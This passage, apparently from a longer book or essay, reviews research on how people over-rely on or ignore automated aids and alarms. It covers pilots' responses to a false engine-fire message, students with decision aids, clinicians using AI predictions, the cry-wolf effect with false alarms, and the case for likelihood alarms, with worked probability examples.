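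Students who had experienced missed faults watched more closely for them, but checked the diagnoses no more thoroughly than other students did. In a 2006 experiment by the same laboratory, wrong diagnoses in training had made people check later diagnoses more carefully, but not watch more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to keep separate estimates of how well a machine does each of its tasks, and to revise only the one that the failure concerns. If complacency were a general attitude of self-satisfaction, either kind of failure should have reduced it. Training meant to prevent overreliance would therefore need to include every important kind of failure.

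Failures also seem to influence people more than successes do. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a similar simulation to follow how people's trust and checking developed over time, and found that a failure of the aid had stronger effects than a run of reliable work. This is partly good reasoning. If an aid is right either 99% or 90% of the time, one error multiplies the odds that it is the worse aid by ten, while a correct answer reduces them by only about 9%, so it takes about 24 correct answers to cancel one error.

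### Attention as the scarce resource

Parasuraman and Manzey brought the two lines of research together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself, and they explained it by similar attentional processes. How strongly either appears depends on the person, the situation and the machine, and on how these affect one another over time.

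Their conclusion about practice is consistent with the Berlin training results. The Berlin students improved because the experimenters deliberately included failures in the training. In ordinary practice with a reliable machine, people almost always see it work, so they have little reason to check it more.

The attention account and the optimal monitor often lead to the same prediction. A busy person looks less often at a reliable machine, and should do so. They differ over what happens during a look. The formula for the best interval between looks assumes that anyone who looks at a failed machine will notice the failure. In the 2008 experiment, about a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues later suggested that people who make such errors may see the contradiction and discount it, or may look at the reading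 without taking it in. Someone who did either would get a perfect score for checking if the experimenter only counted clicks. People can therefore rely too much on a machine even if they look at it as often as the optimal monitor would, so an experimenter who wants to detect overreliance has to test what people took in as well as where they looked.

People with competing tasks also take longer to discover that a machine has become less reliable. Tan and colleagues (2026) consider automation that gets worse silently, so that operators have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while they work. As a rough illustration, suppose a machine's error rate rises from 1% to 10%, and the monitor initially puts the odds at 100 to 1 against such a change. Each error the monitor sees multiplies the odds of a change by 10, and each correct output reduces them by about 9%. On average, the monitor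 has to check about 32 outputs before the odds are even. If other work leaves time to check only one output in ten, the machine will produce about 320 outputs in that time, including about 32 errors, of which the monitor will have seen about three.

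## The false engine fire: following a display against other evidence

In the complacency experiments, people missed faults that a machine did not flag. A machine can also report a fault that isn't there, and a person who believes the report may do something harmful. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied both kinds of mistake. They defined an error of omission as missing an event because an automatic aid has not flagged it, and an error of commission as following a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it or despite other evidence. They attributed both errors to automation bias.

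### Pilots and a fire message

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the separate dials. The pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). At one point, the screen for engine faults showed a false message that an engine was on fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

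Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that a message on that screen was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when explaining their decisions, were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. An accident investigator interviewing a crew could therefore hear a sincere account of a check that never happened. The false memory may also keep the pilot from learning anything, since someone who believes they looked has no reason to look more carefully next time.

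Everyone received the false message, so the result cannot show what pilots would have done in a less automated cockpit. Aviation Today mentions an experiment by other researchers that did make this comparison. In it, 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed faults shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists.

### Students with perfect gauges

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999). Their participants were 80 undergraduates, not pilots. Some later accounts confuse the two studies, and one passage in Aviation Today calls the students "pilots".

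*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a personal computer. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 such events in all. For half the students, an automatic aid announced the events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

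Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Those with the aid also obeyed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student never obeyed a wrong instruction, and 23% obeyed all six. (In one passage Skitka gives 65% as the share of unflagged events that the aided students handled correctly, but the averages make that 59%.)

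These error rates are high, but the students with the aid did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The 6.0 is the total minus the other averages.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The unaided students scored much better on the unflagged events than on the 88 ordinary events, partly because the experimenters counted any response to an unflagged event as a success, even pressing the wrong button.

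Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the events where it worked and about six fewer on the twelve events where it failed. They were better off with the aid if all mistakes were equally bad, but worse off if mistakes on those twelve events were more than about 1.8 times as bad as the others.

But the students could have used both the aid and the gauges by treating each announcement as a reason to glance at the gauge or map. That would have kept most of the aid's benefit and avoided the wrong responses. A glance does take attention from the joystick, but the students with the aid tracked the target no better than the others and found the work just as difficult, so any attention they saved by not checking brought no measurable benefit.

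The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. It flagged 94% of events, and about 94% of its instructions were correct. After the last flight, the students put these figures at 81% and 82% on average. They may have trusted the aid more at the start, though.

### Not looking, or not believing

According to Aviation Today, Skitka and her colleagues proposed three explanations. People prefer to save mental effort, and an aid that is usually right lets them skip checking. They may also treat the computer as an authority that knows better than they do. Or they may share responsibility with it as they would with a colleague and try less hard as a result, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1989 experiment that Skitka cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

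The students' questionnaires fit the idea of shared responsibility. Students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the gauges and the map, or that it made them more accurate, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and around 0.6 for commissions. Students who thought that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 and −0.44. (The text of the report describes these two figures the other way round, as if greater trust went with fewer errors.) These correlations don't prove what caused what, since a student who had stopped checking might well conclude afterwards that the aid had been in charge.

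People may follow a wrong display because they save effort by not looking at the other evidence, or because they defer to the display as an authority and discount evidence they have seen. To find out which happens, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reported that engine 1 was on fire while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students knew what both sources showed and how often each was right. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they had no significant preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the flight simulation had obeyed wrong instructions because they did not look at the gauges.

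The evidence is indirect, because a student reading a scenario has no joystick task and no time pressure. Some of the Berlin students accepted a wrong diagnosis after opening every reading that contradicted it, so looking at contrary readings does not always prevent the error.

In two more scenarios, one about a car and one about a nuclear reactor, either the computer or the gauges indicated that action was needed while the other source showed no problem. Students now tended to follow whichever source indicated a need for action, even if it was somewhat less reliable. Skitka regarded this as a bias, but it may have been a sensible response to the stakes. Suppose the odds of overheating are even beforehand, a computer that is right 80% of the time indicates that the reactor is overheating, and gauges that are right 90% of the time show nothing wrong. The chance of overheating is then about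 31%. Shutting down is the better choice if ignoring a real fault is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown, and the students knew that a fault might release radioactivity. A realistic base rate would be far lower than one in two and could make shutting down the worse choice, but the scenario did not give one.

### What reduced the errors

In the study of pilots, making them answerable for their performance had no significant effect. But Mosier and colleagues noticed that pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation against other evidence more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that holding people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions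 did reduce automation bias.

Skitka tested three other remedies in an experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they had to. They told a third group that it had to check, and also explained the two errors and how to prevent them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared next to every instruction.

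None of this reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Only the explanation reduced errors of commission. Students who received it obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those taught only that they must check and 3.84 for those taught that they could check. Even with the best training, students obeyed more than four in ten wrong instructions. The word "Verify" appeared with both correct and wrong instructions, so it didn't help students tell which ones to doubt.

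The second crew member's failure is more surprising. If two people each miss 31% of unflagged events independently, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 times out of six. Yet pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch displays, and the problems may have taken most of their attention. Each partner may also have counted on the other. Professional two-pilot crews in a related NASA simulation made the same kinds of error, although that study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

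Telling people that a machine can fail does not always protect them, since the 1999 students had heard this before they started. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports more recent experiments in which a warning about possible mistakes made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and accountability, so a remedy that works with one system may fail with another.

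Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can lead to the wrong remedy. It suggests that the operator is at fault, so managers prescribe training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes of the behaviour. In the flight simulation, for instance, a designer could have placed each instruction beside the gauge it referred to, so that nobody could read one without seeing the other.

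### What a well-calibrated pilot would do

Shutting down an engine because of a single message can be the right decision. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten fire messages are true. A pilot who has no way to check should shut down the engine unless losing a healthy engine is more than nine times as bad as leaving a burning one running. As with the leak alarm, it can be right to act even on a message that is probably false, if ignoring a true one would do enough harm. We therefore can't tell from the number of pilots who shut down the engine whether they had misjudged the message.

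The pilots in the simulator, however, could check the other indicators. Suppose that checking would show whether the fire was real. In one case out of ten, it saves a healthy engine, and in the other nine it delays the response to a real fire. The pilot should check first if the delay does less than a ninth as much harm as a needless shutdown. Checking is less useful when the message is more accurate. If 99 messages in 100 are true, the delay must do less than one ninety-ninth as much harm for checking to be worthwhile.

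Real indicators are imperfect, but several of them together can outweigh a fairly reliable message. Suppose each of the five shows a fire in 80% of real fires and in 5% of other cases, and that they fail independently. Each normal reading then divides the odds of a fire by 4.75. Starting from the message's odds of 9 to 1, the probability changes like this:

| Other indicators found normal | Probability of a fire |
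|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

After two normal readings, a fire is less likely than not, but a cautious pilot might still shut down the engine. After five normal readings, shutting down makes sense only if an ignored fire is about 270 times as bad as a needless shutdown. If the indicators share a sensor or react slowly to a new fire, normal readings are weaker evidence against a fire than calculated here.

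Skipping the check is thus a clearer sign of error than shutting down the engine. Shutting down is right for a wide range of probabilities and stakes, while acting without checking is right only if the message is almost certain to be true or if seconds matter a great deal. Researchers need a standard before they can call anyone overreliant, and the pilots' questionnaire answers provide one. The pilots acted on the message even though, by their own account, it was not enough.

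Their training may partly excuse them. EASA's *Checklist Memory Items* (2013), a research paper for the European aviation safety regulator, explains that crews memorise the immediate actions for certain emergencies and carry them out without consulting the checklist. Airline pilots in *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* suggested that having to act from memory implies urgency, and people who hurry make more mistakes. Pilots also meet engine fires mostly in simulators, where a fire message usually means that the instructor is testing the fire drill. A pilot trained this way had good reason to expect a real fire, but could still have glanced at the other indicators with little delay.

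The students had less excuse, because their gauges were always right and on the same screen as the aid. They estimated that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong. At that rate, checking the gauges is worthwhile if a wrong response is more than about six times as bad as the effort of looking. A reviewer of AI-written code who could run a quick test is in a similar position. But the students were taking part for course credit, and may have cared so little about a wrong response that even a glance seemed too much trouble.

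### Clinicians and a silent AI

Doctors who use AI predictions can make the same two errors, and they usually have no perfect gauge to consult. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians from nine US states on decisions about treating acute respiratory failure. The researchers compared decisions made with no AI, with a wrong AI prediction shown, and with the wrong prediction withheld. Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong is called selective prediction.

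When clinicians saw the wrong predictions, their accuracy fell significantly. They treated more patients who did not need treatment and left untreated more patients who did. If they were following the AI, both mistakes are errors of commission in Skitka and Mosier's sense, since the AI can be wrong in either direction. The comparison covers only cases where the AI was wrong, so it measures the harm done by wrong predictions, not whether clinicians would do better or worse with the system overall. The students with the imperfect aid did better overall.

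Withholding the wrong predictions improved accuracy again, but clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI. This resembles an error of omission, as if they had taken the lack of a prediction to mean that the patient didn't need treatment. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI in clinical decisions, calls this tendency "AI Omission Trust".

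When an AI withholds a doubtful prediction, its silence is little evidence about whether the patient is ill, whereas the silence of a good alarm is evidence that nothing is wrong. Clinicians who had used AI before did not leave more patients untreated when the AI was silent. They may have learned this difference from experience, but clinicians who choose to use AI may also differ from the rest in other ways.

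## False alarms and misses: how people respond to unreliable alarms

The pilots in the fire simulation believed the one false message they received. People who work with the same alarm every day may hear hundreds of false ones, and in time they may respond slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz developed laboratory experiments on it, which he described in his 1984 book, *Cry Wolf*. He told people to expect something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, and then cancelled the threat. When he announced it again, they reacted with less fear than the first time.

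Some of that loss of fear is reasonable, since a cancelled threat is evidence about the next one. By Laplace's rule of succession, someone with no prior opinion would lower their estimate of the chance of a shock from one in two to one in three after one cancelled threat. But a calm operator can still answer every alarm, so later researchers measured what people did when an alarm sounded.

### Fast answers and slow ones

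In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people doing a tracking task mostly responded slowly to warnings when few were true, and responded quickly when most were true. When the proportion of true warnings was in between, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. Averaging these times would have given a moderately slow response that people seldom made. People seem to have chosen between dropping the tracking task at once and leaving the warning until later, rather than gradually losing interest in the warnings.

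Manzey and colleagues report that people still responded quickly more often than slowly when 39% of the warnings were true, but that slow responses were more common at 25%. Getty's group judged this cry-wolf pattern to be close to the best policy for the payments. If so, a quick response to a true warning must have been worth between about 1.6 and 3 times what it cost to interrupt the tracking for a false one. With a larger bonus for speed, people should have kept responding quickly to even less reliable warnings.

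### Answering a share of the alarms

People do not always choose so well. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-and-eye task and interrupted it with alarms. The alarms used sounds from airliner cockpits and ranged from a green light with a mild sound to a red light with an urgent one. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, another form of the probability matching that Craig found in vigilance tasks. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

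If 25 of 100 alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, a person who matches their response rate to the rate of true alarms will answer 25 alarms at random, and only about a quarter of those will be true.

| Policy | Real events met | Wasted responses | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| Answer 25 at random | about 6 | about 19 | about 62 |
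| Answer none | 0 | 0 | 75 |

Matching does a quarter of the good of answering everything, at a quarter of the price. If answering is worthwhile, the person gives up three-quarters of the benefit, and if it isn't, the person pays for responses that should never have been made. Every alarm has the same chance of being true, so if one is worth answering, all of them are. The formula for the best criterion then reduces to a simple rule, which is to answer every alarm when

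**share of alarms that are true ÷ share that are false > cost of a wasted response ÷ benefit of meeting a real event**

and otherwise to answer none. With 25% true, a real event has to be worth more than three wasted responses. If it is worth ten, answering everything gains 175 units per 100 alarms and matching gains only about 44. If it is worth one, answering everything loses 50 units, matching loses about 12, and ignoring the alarms loses nothing.

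Matching hurt performance very little in the vigilance example with a d′ of 2, because the person monitoring could see the signals and reported the most convincing ones. Someone who has only the alarm cannot judge which alarms are more convincing.

There is one good reason to answer some alarms that otherwise wouldn't be worth answering. If people can find out whether an alarm was true only by responding to it, occasional responses let them check whether the alarm has become more reliable. That would justify a few responses, but it wouldn't justify matching the share of alarms they answer to the share that are true.

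Manzey's group made the best policy easier to work out. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students did mental arithmetic while checking containers in a simulated chemical plant. A red light came on for 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied how common faults were across five groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a group's alarms were true. The students practised with feedback and then saw a table of the alarm's hits, misses and false alarms. Each correct decision earned two points and each wrong one lost two, so the best policy was to answer every alarm if more than half were true and none if fewer than half were.

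The average response rates again looked much like matching, at least in the three groups where half of the alarms or fewer were true. But 35 of the 56 students either answered or ignored at least 90% of their alarms. In those three groups, 16 students ignored nearly all of their alarms, three answered nearly all, and 16 answered some. Averaging people who always respond with people who never do can produce a rate that resembles matching even if nobody matches.

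Those who answered some alarms mostly answered more than matching would require. When 10% of alarms were true, they answered 20%, which would make them right about 74% of the time, compared with 90% if they had ignored every alarm. Manzey's group think these students were reluctant to do nothing when an alarm sounded, so they compromised. The students may have cared more about faulty containers than the scoring warranted, but then they should have answered every alarm.

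All-or-none responding was much more common among Manzey's students than among Bliss's, probably partly because Manzey's students knew the exact figures. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because someone who matches their response rate to an alarm that is right 90% of the time answers nine in ten alarms and so counts as all-or-none.

### Trusting the sound and trusting the silence

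An alarm can also fail by staying silent when there is a problem. In articles from 2001 and 2004, the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no action when it is silent. Compliance should depend on how often alarms are true, and reliance on how often silence is correct. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, while misses should reduce only reliance.

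Eye movements gave some support to the idea that people respond differently to misses and false alarms. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had people fly a simulated drone, search the ground and monitor the aircraft's systems with an alarm that was right 60% of the time. When the alarm tended to miss faults, people looked away from the ground search. When it tended to give false alarms, they were slower to look at the system gauges after an alert.

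A stricter test partly contradicted Meyer's prediction. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a report that became a journal article the next year, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

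| Aid | Sensitivity to failures (d′) | Seconds to respond when the alarm was true | Tracking error before any failure or alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 (no alarm) | 131 |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 | 98 |
| False alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 | 243 |
| Misses | 2.61 | 0.37 | 182 |

(The text of the report gives the first two tracking figures the other way round, which contradicts its own statement that the perfect aid seemed to help.)

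Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. Students whose aid missed some failures responded to its alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid. Their tracking suffered because they had to keep checking the gauge, and they caught 95% of the failures the aid missed.

False alarms made students slower to answer true alarms, as expected. Students with this aid also tracked badly while it was silent, even though it never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no aid, whose performance they could have matched by ignoring the alarm.

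It is less clear that these students had stopped trusting the alarm when it was silent. Their alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so they could expect one in nearly every trial. They may have looked at the gauge early to help them judge the alarm when it came. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but pointed out that the students were slower to respond, not faster. They also suggested that the constant interruptions disrupted the tracking, or that false alarms are so noticeable that they damage trust in the whole device.

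In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested the last idea by making both kinds of error equally noticeable. Sixty students searched blurred pictures of nine digits for a 3. They saw a red or green cue before each picture and learned after each answer whether they had been right. The researchers measured how far each cue moved a student's criterion from its position without cues. Changing the accuracy of the green cues did not affect how students responded to red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, students did not use the green ones, even though 90% of those were correct.

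This is hard to defend, because the students ignored useful information that they had ample opportunity to learn about. They underused the cues in general. In the groups with the better cues, copying the cue every time would have given a d′ of 3.03, but students who had both the cue and the picture reached 2.39 at best.

Fear of missing something may explain why people so easily stop relying on alarms. In 2016, Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, gave 72 students a similar task and let them look at the picture again for a small charge. Some students believed they were screening for cancer, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue. When the system was prone to false alarms, the students who believed they were screening for cancer often looked again, whether or not the cue had indicated a target, while the others seldom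 did. The payments were the same for both groups, so the payments cannot justify the extra looks, although the stakes in a real cancer clinic easily might.

False alarms do not always do more harm than misses. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots keep a cursor on target while an alert warned them of other aircraft. In one experiment the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms in 80 encounters, and in a second it made four misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots in the second experiment complied with the alert less but judged conflicts more accurately and tracked the target better. About 72% of the alerts in that experiment were true, compared with 56% in Dixon's false-alarm group. Lowering an alarm's threshold seems to help as long as most of its alarms remain true, because people can attend more to other tasks when the alarm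 misses less.

### The 70% estimate

Designers need to know how unreliable an alarm can be before people do better without it. Wickens and Dixon proposed a figure in 2007. They gathered 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people with none. A comparison usually scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 otherwise. They plotted these scores against the aid's reliability, the share of cases it classified correctly. The best-fitting line crossed zero at 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), and below that point an aid was more likely to harm performance than to help.

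Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis with stricter methods. They left out studies without a proper unaided group and measured how much each aid helped or harmed, not just whether the difference was statistically significant. Their 34 comparisons gave a similar crossing point, 65%, but the interval now ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation.

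Their list of results shows why the estimate is so uncertain. Every comparison in which an aid made performance worse comes from two studies by Dixon and Wickens's own group, in which people did several tasks at once. In another laboratory, an aid that was right 67% of the time greatly improved performance when people did only a visual search task. The harm may therefore depend as much on how busy people are as on how reliable the aid is.

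In principle, even a poor aid should never make anyone worse off. Suppose events and non-events are equally common, and someone with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time alone. An independent aid that is right 70% of the time could raise this to about 86% if the person gave it just enough weight to settle the doubtful cases. Someone who always followed the aid would be right only 70% of the time. If aids begin to do harm at roughly 70% accuracy, it is because people give poor aids too much weight or because the aids interrupt them.

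A designer also cannot apply the figure to rare events without deciding which cases to count. If every correct silence counts, an alarm that never sounds would look highly reliable, like the operator who never reports a leak. Rein and colleagues had this problem with Conflict Probe, a program that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. Its reliability was above their whole confidence interval, and so good enough, when they counted a large set of the aircraft pairs it had correctly left unflagged. It was below the interval, and much too poor, when they counted none of those pairs.

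Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ adaptation to imperfect automation*, tested alarms with reliability above and below the supposed limit. They used a newer version of the flight simulation from the 1993 complacency experiments, with 65 engineering students. Four groups had alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of gauge faults, and a fifth had no alarm. All four alarms helped, and the most reliable helped most. But students with the 69% alarm had to work harder at dividing their attention and did worse on one of their other tasks, which the researchers would have missed if they had measured only the gauge task.

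### Alerts in real control rooms

In a laboratory, participants lose a few points at most for a false alarm, and a missed event harms nobody. Air traffic controllers have more at stake, and they get many false alarms. Their conflict alert sounds when two aircraft seem likely to come too close within two or three minutes. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, examined how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. They estimated that, for aircraft en route between airports, 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances.

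Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in the radar records of 495 conflict alerts. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, which could suggest a cry-wolf effect, but they did not respond more slowly, and there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the analysis, also found that aircraft did not come too close to each other more often where false alerts were more common.

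These controllers could see the aircraft on radar, so they did not have to guess which alerts were true. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so the alert gave them no new information. They depended on the system more when the paths of two aircraft were hard to picture, which is when an automatic warning is most useful.

The result conflicts less with the laboratory findings than it seems to. Even at the worst centre, about 42% of alerts were true. People in Getty's experiment still mostly responded quickly when 39% were true, although they had much less at stake. The field study therefore shows that controllers cope well when about half of their alerts are false, but it cannot show how they respond when nearly all are false.

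Some controllers do work with alerts that bad. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in the upper airspace of West Africa. Experts judged 313 of them to be false. By the rule for answering alarms, ignoring them all would be right only if missing a real conflict were less than about 157 times as bad as attending to a false one. Since a missed conflict can end in a collision, controllers should look at every alert, even though they might work for months without finding a true one.

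### When people can check

The students in Manzey's first experiment could not check an alarm before responding, the way a controller can by looking at the radar. In his second experiment, 80 students could check by opening an image of the container. This took about eight seconds and showed for certain whether the container was faulty, but the students could not do any arithmetic in that time.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the groups where 10% or 30% of the alarms were true, only two students ignored more than half of them, and none ignored nearly all. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one with 90% true alarms, where students more often acted at once. As a result, students made the best decisions in the group with 10% true alarms, where they responded correctly to 98% of alarms, compared with 87% in the group with 90% true alarms.

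Manzey's group had expected students to check most often when half of the alarms were true, because uncertainty is greatest then. An alarm with a 10% chance of being true leaves as much uncertainty as one with a 90% chance, and both kinds of mistake counted equally in the scoring. Yet students with the 90% alarm mostly accepted a one-in-ten risk of reworking a good container, while students with the 10% alarm checked rather than accept the same risk of passing a faulty one. The group called this over-checking.

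Given how the students were paid, ignoring the alarms was at most a small mistake when 10% of them were true. Each block of 100 containers then had about 42 alarms, of which about four were true, and checking them all would have gained about 17 points. Students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 14 fewer sums per block than similar groups in the first experiment, and so lost about 21 points. This comparison is rough because it involves different people and averages over three groups. When 30% of alarms were true, checking every alarm would have gained about 56 points, so it was clearly the right policy.

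Students were even more sensitive to misses. They checked hardly any green lights when 98% of them were correct, but about 40% of them when 93% were correct. In the first experiment, where students could not check, they kept trusting the green light at both levels. One reason people fail to check when an alarm is silent may be that checking is impossible or too much trouble.

In a third experiment, with 60 students, a check took about 14 seconds, nearly twice as long as before. Students checked somewhat less, especially after green lights, but only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

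Extra work made more difference. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had to do the arithmetic and also open and close valves in the right order to change the coolant. When 10% of alarms were true, students now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. When 70% were true, students mostly acted without checking. They still checked most often when 30% or 50% were true, which is where checking was most useful. Busy people first gave up the least useful checks, as an optimal monitor in the complacency debate would. If an operator ignores a true alarm, an investigator should find out how much other work the operator had before blaming the operator or false alarms.

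A plant can therefore reduce the cry-wolf effect without a better detector, by making the evidence easy to check and giving operators enough time to check it. When there isn't time to check and missing a real event would be disastrous, Manzey's group recommend a binding order to respond to every alarm, however many are false. Airline pilots already follow such an order when a system warns them of an imminent collision. The order prevents matching, and operators no longer have to estimate the odds and the stakes within seconds. Where neither checking nor a fixed order is practical, the remaining option is to include more information in the alarm itself, such as how likely it is to be true.

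## Showing how likely the alarm is to be true

A plain alarm does not show how far a reading has passed the cut-off, although the machine has measured it. In the 1980s engineering psychologists worked out what is lost by leaving this out and began to test likelihood alarms, which show how probable the event is. The operator combines that likelihood with whatever else they know, whereas Edwards had asked people to judge the likelihoods and used a computer to combine them.

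### Setting the alarm for the pair

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated an alarm and its operator as two detectors in series. The alarm sounds when the evidence passes its criterion, and the operator then checks the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Designers usually choose the criterion that gives the alarm alone the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this is not the best criterion for the pair, whose performance depends heavily on how the operator handles alarms.

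An operator can reject a false alarm but never looks into an event the machine has missed. This is a reason to set the alarm to sound on weaker evidence, but it will then sound more often, and each alarm takes time to check.

A made-up example shows both effects. Suppose half of all cases are leaks, all mistakes are equally bad, and the machine has a d′ of 2. The operator inspects a case only when the alarm sounds, using separate evidence with a d′ of 3. With the criterion that is best for the machine alone, the alarm sounds in half of all cases, and the operator and machine together are right 90% of the time. With a more lenient criterion that catches 98% of leaks, the alarm sounds in 74% of cases, and together they are right 94% of the time.

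If the operator has time to inspect only half of all cases, about a third of the lenient alarm's warnings go uninspected. The operator's best option is to treat all of those as true, but the pair is then right only 88% of the time, which makes the lenient criterion the worse of the two. Sorkin and Woods therefore advised designers to consider the operator's workload when setting the alarm's criterion.

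The busy operator in this example can't tell which alarms most need inspecting. Suppose the same lenient alarm had two grades, a strong one that is true 96% of the time and a weak one that is true half the time. The operator could act on the strong alarms at once and inspect only the weak ones, which make up 48% of cases. Together, the operator and the alarm would then be right about 95% of the time, without a better sensor or extra work.

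### What an on/off signal leaves out

Grades also give the operator more evidence to combine with their own. If the machine and the person make independent errors, and their evidence follows bell curves of equal width, the best they can do together is

**combined d′ = √(machine's d′² + person's d′²)**

A machine with a d′ of 2 and a person with a d′ of 1 could therefore reach a combined d′ of √5, or about 2.24. To do so, the person needs to know the machine's likelihood ratio for each case and multiply it by the ratio for their own evidence. An on/off alarm reduces all the machine's ratios to two. With the cut-off midway between the curves, every alarm multiplies the odds of an event by 5.3 and every silence divides them by 5.3, however close the reading was to the cut-off.

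The table shows how much this loses when events and non-events are equally common. Its four-grade alarm indicates a 96%, 72%, 28% or 4% chance of an event.

| Evidence used | Correct decisions | Equivalent d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 69.1% | 1.00 |
| Machine alone | 84.1% | 2.00 |
| Person with on/off alarm | 84.8% | 2.06 |
| Person with four-grade alarm | 86.1% | 2.17 |
| Person with the machine's full evidence | 86.8% | 2.24 |

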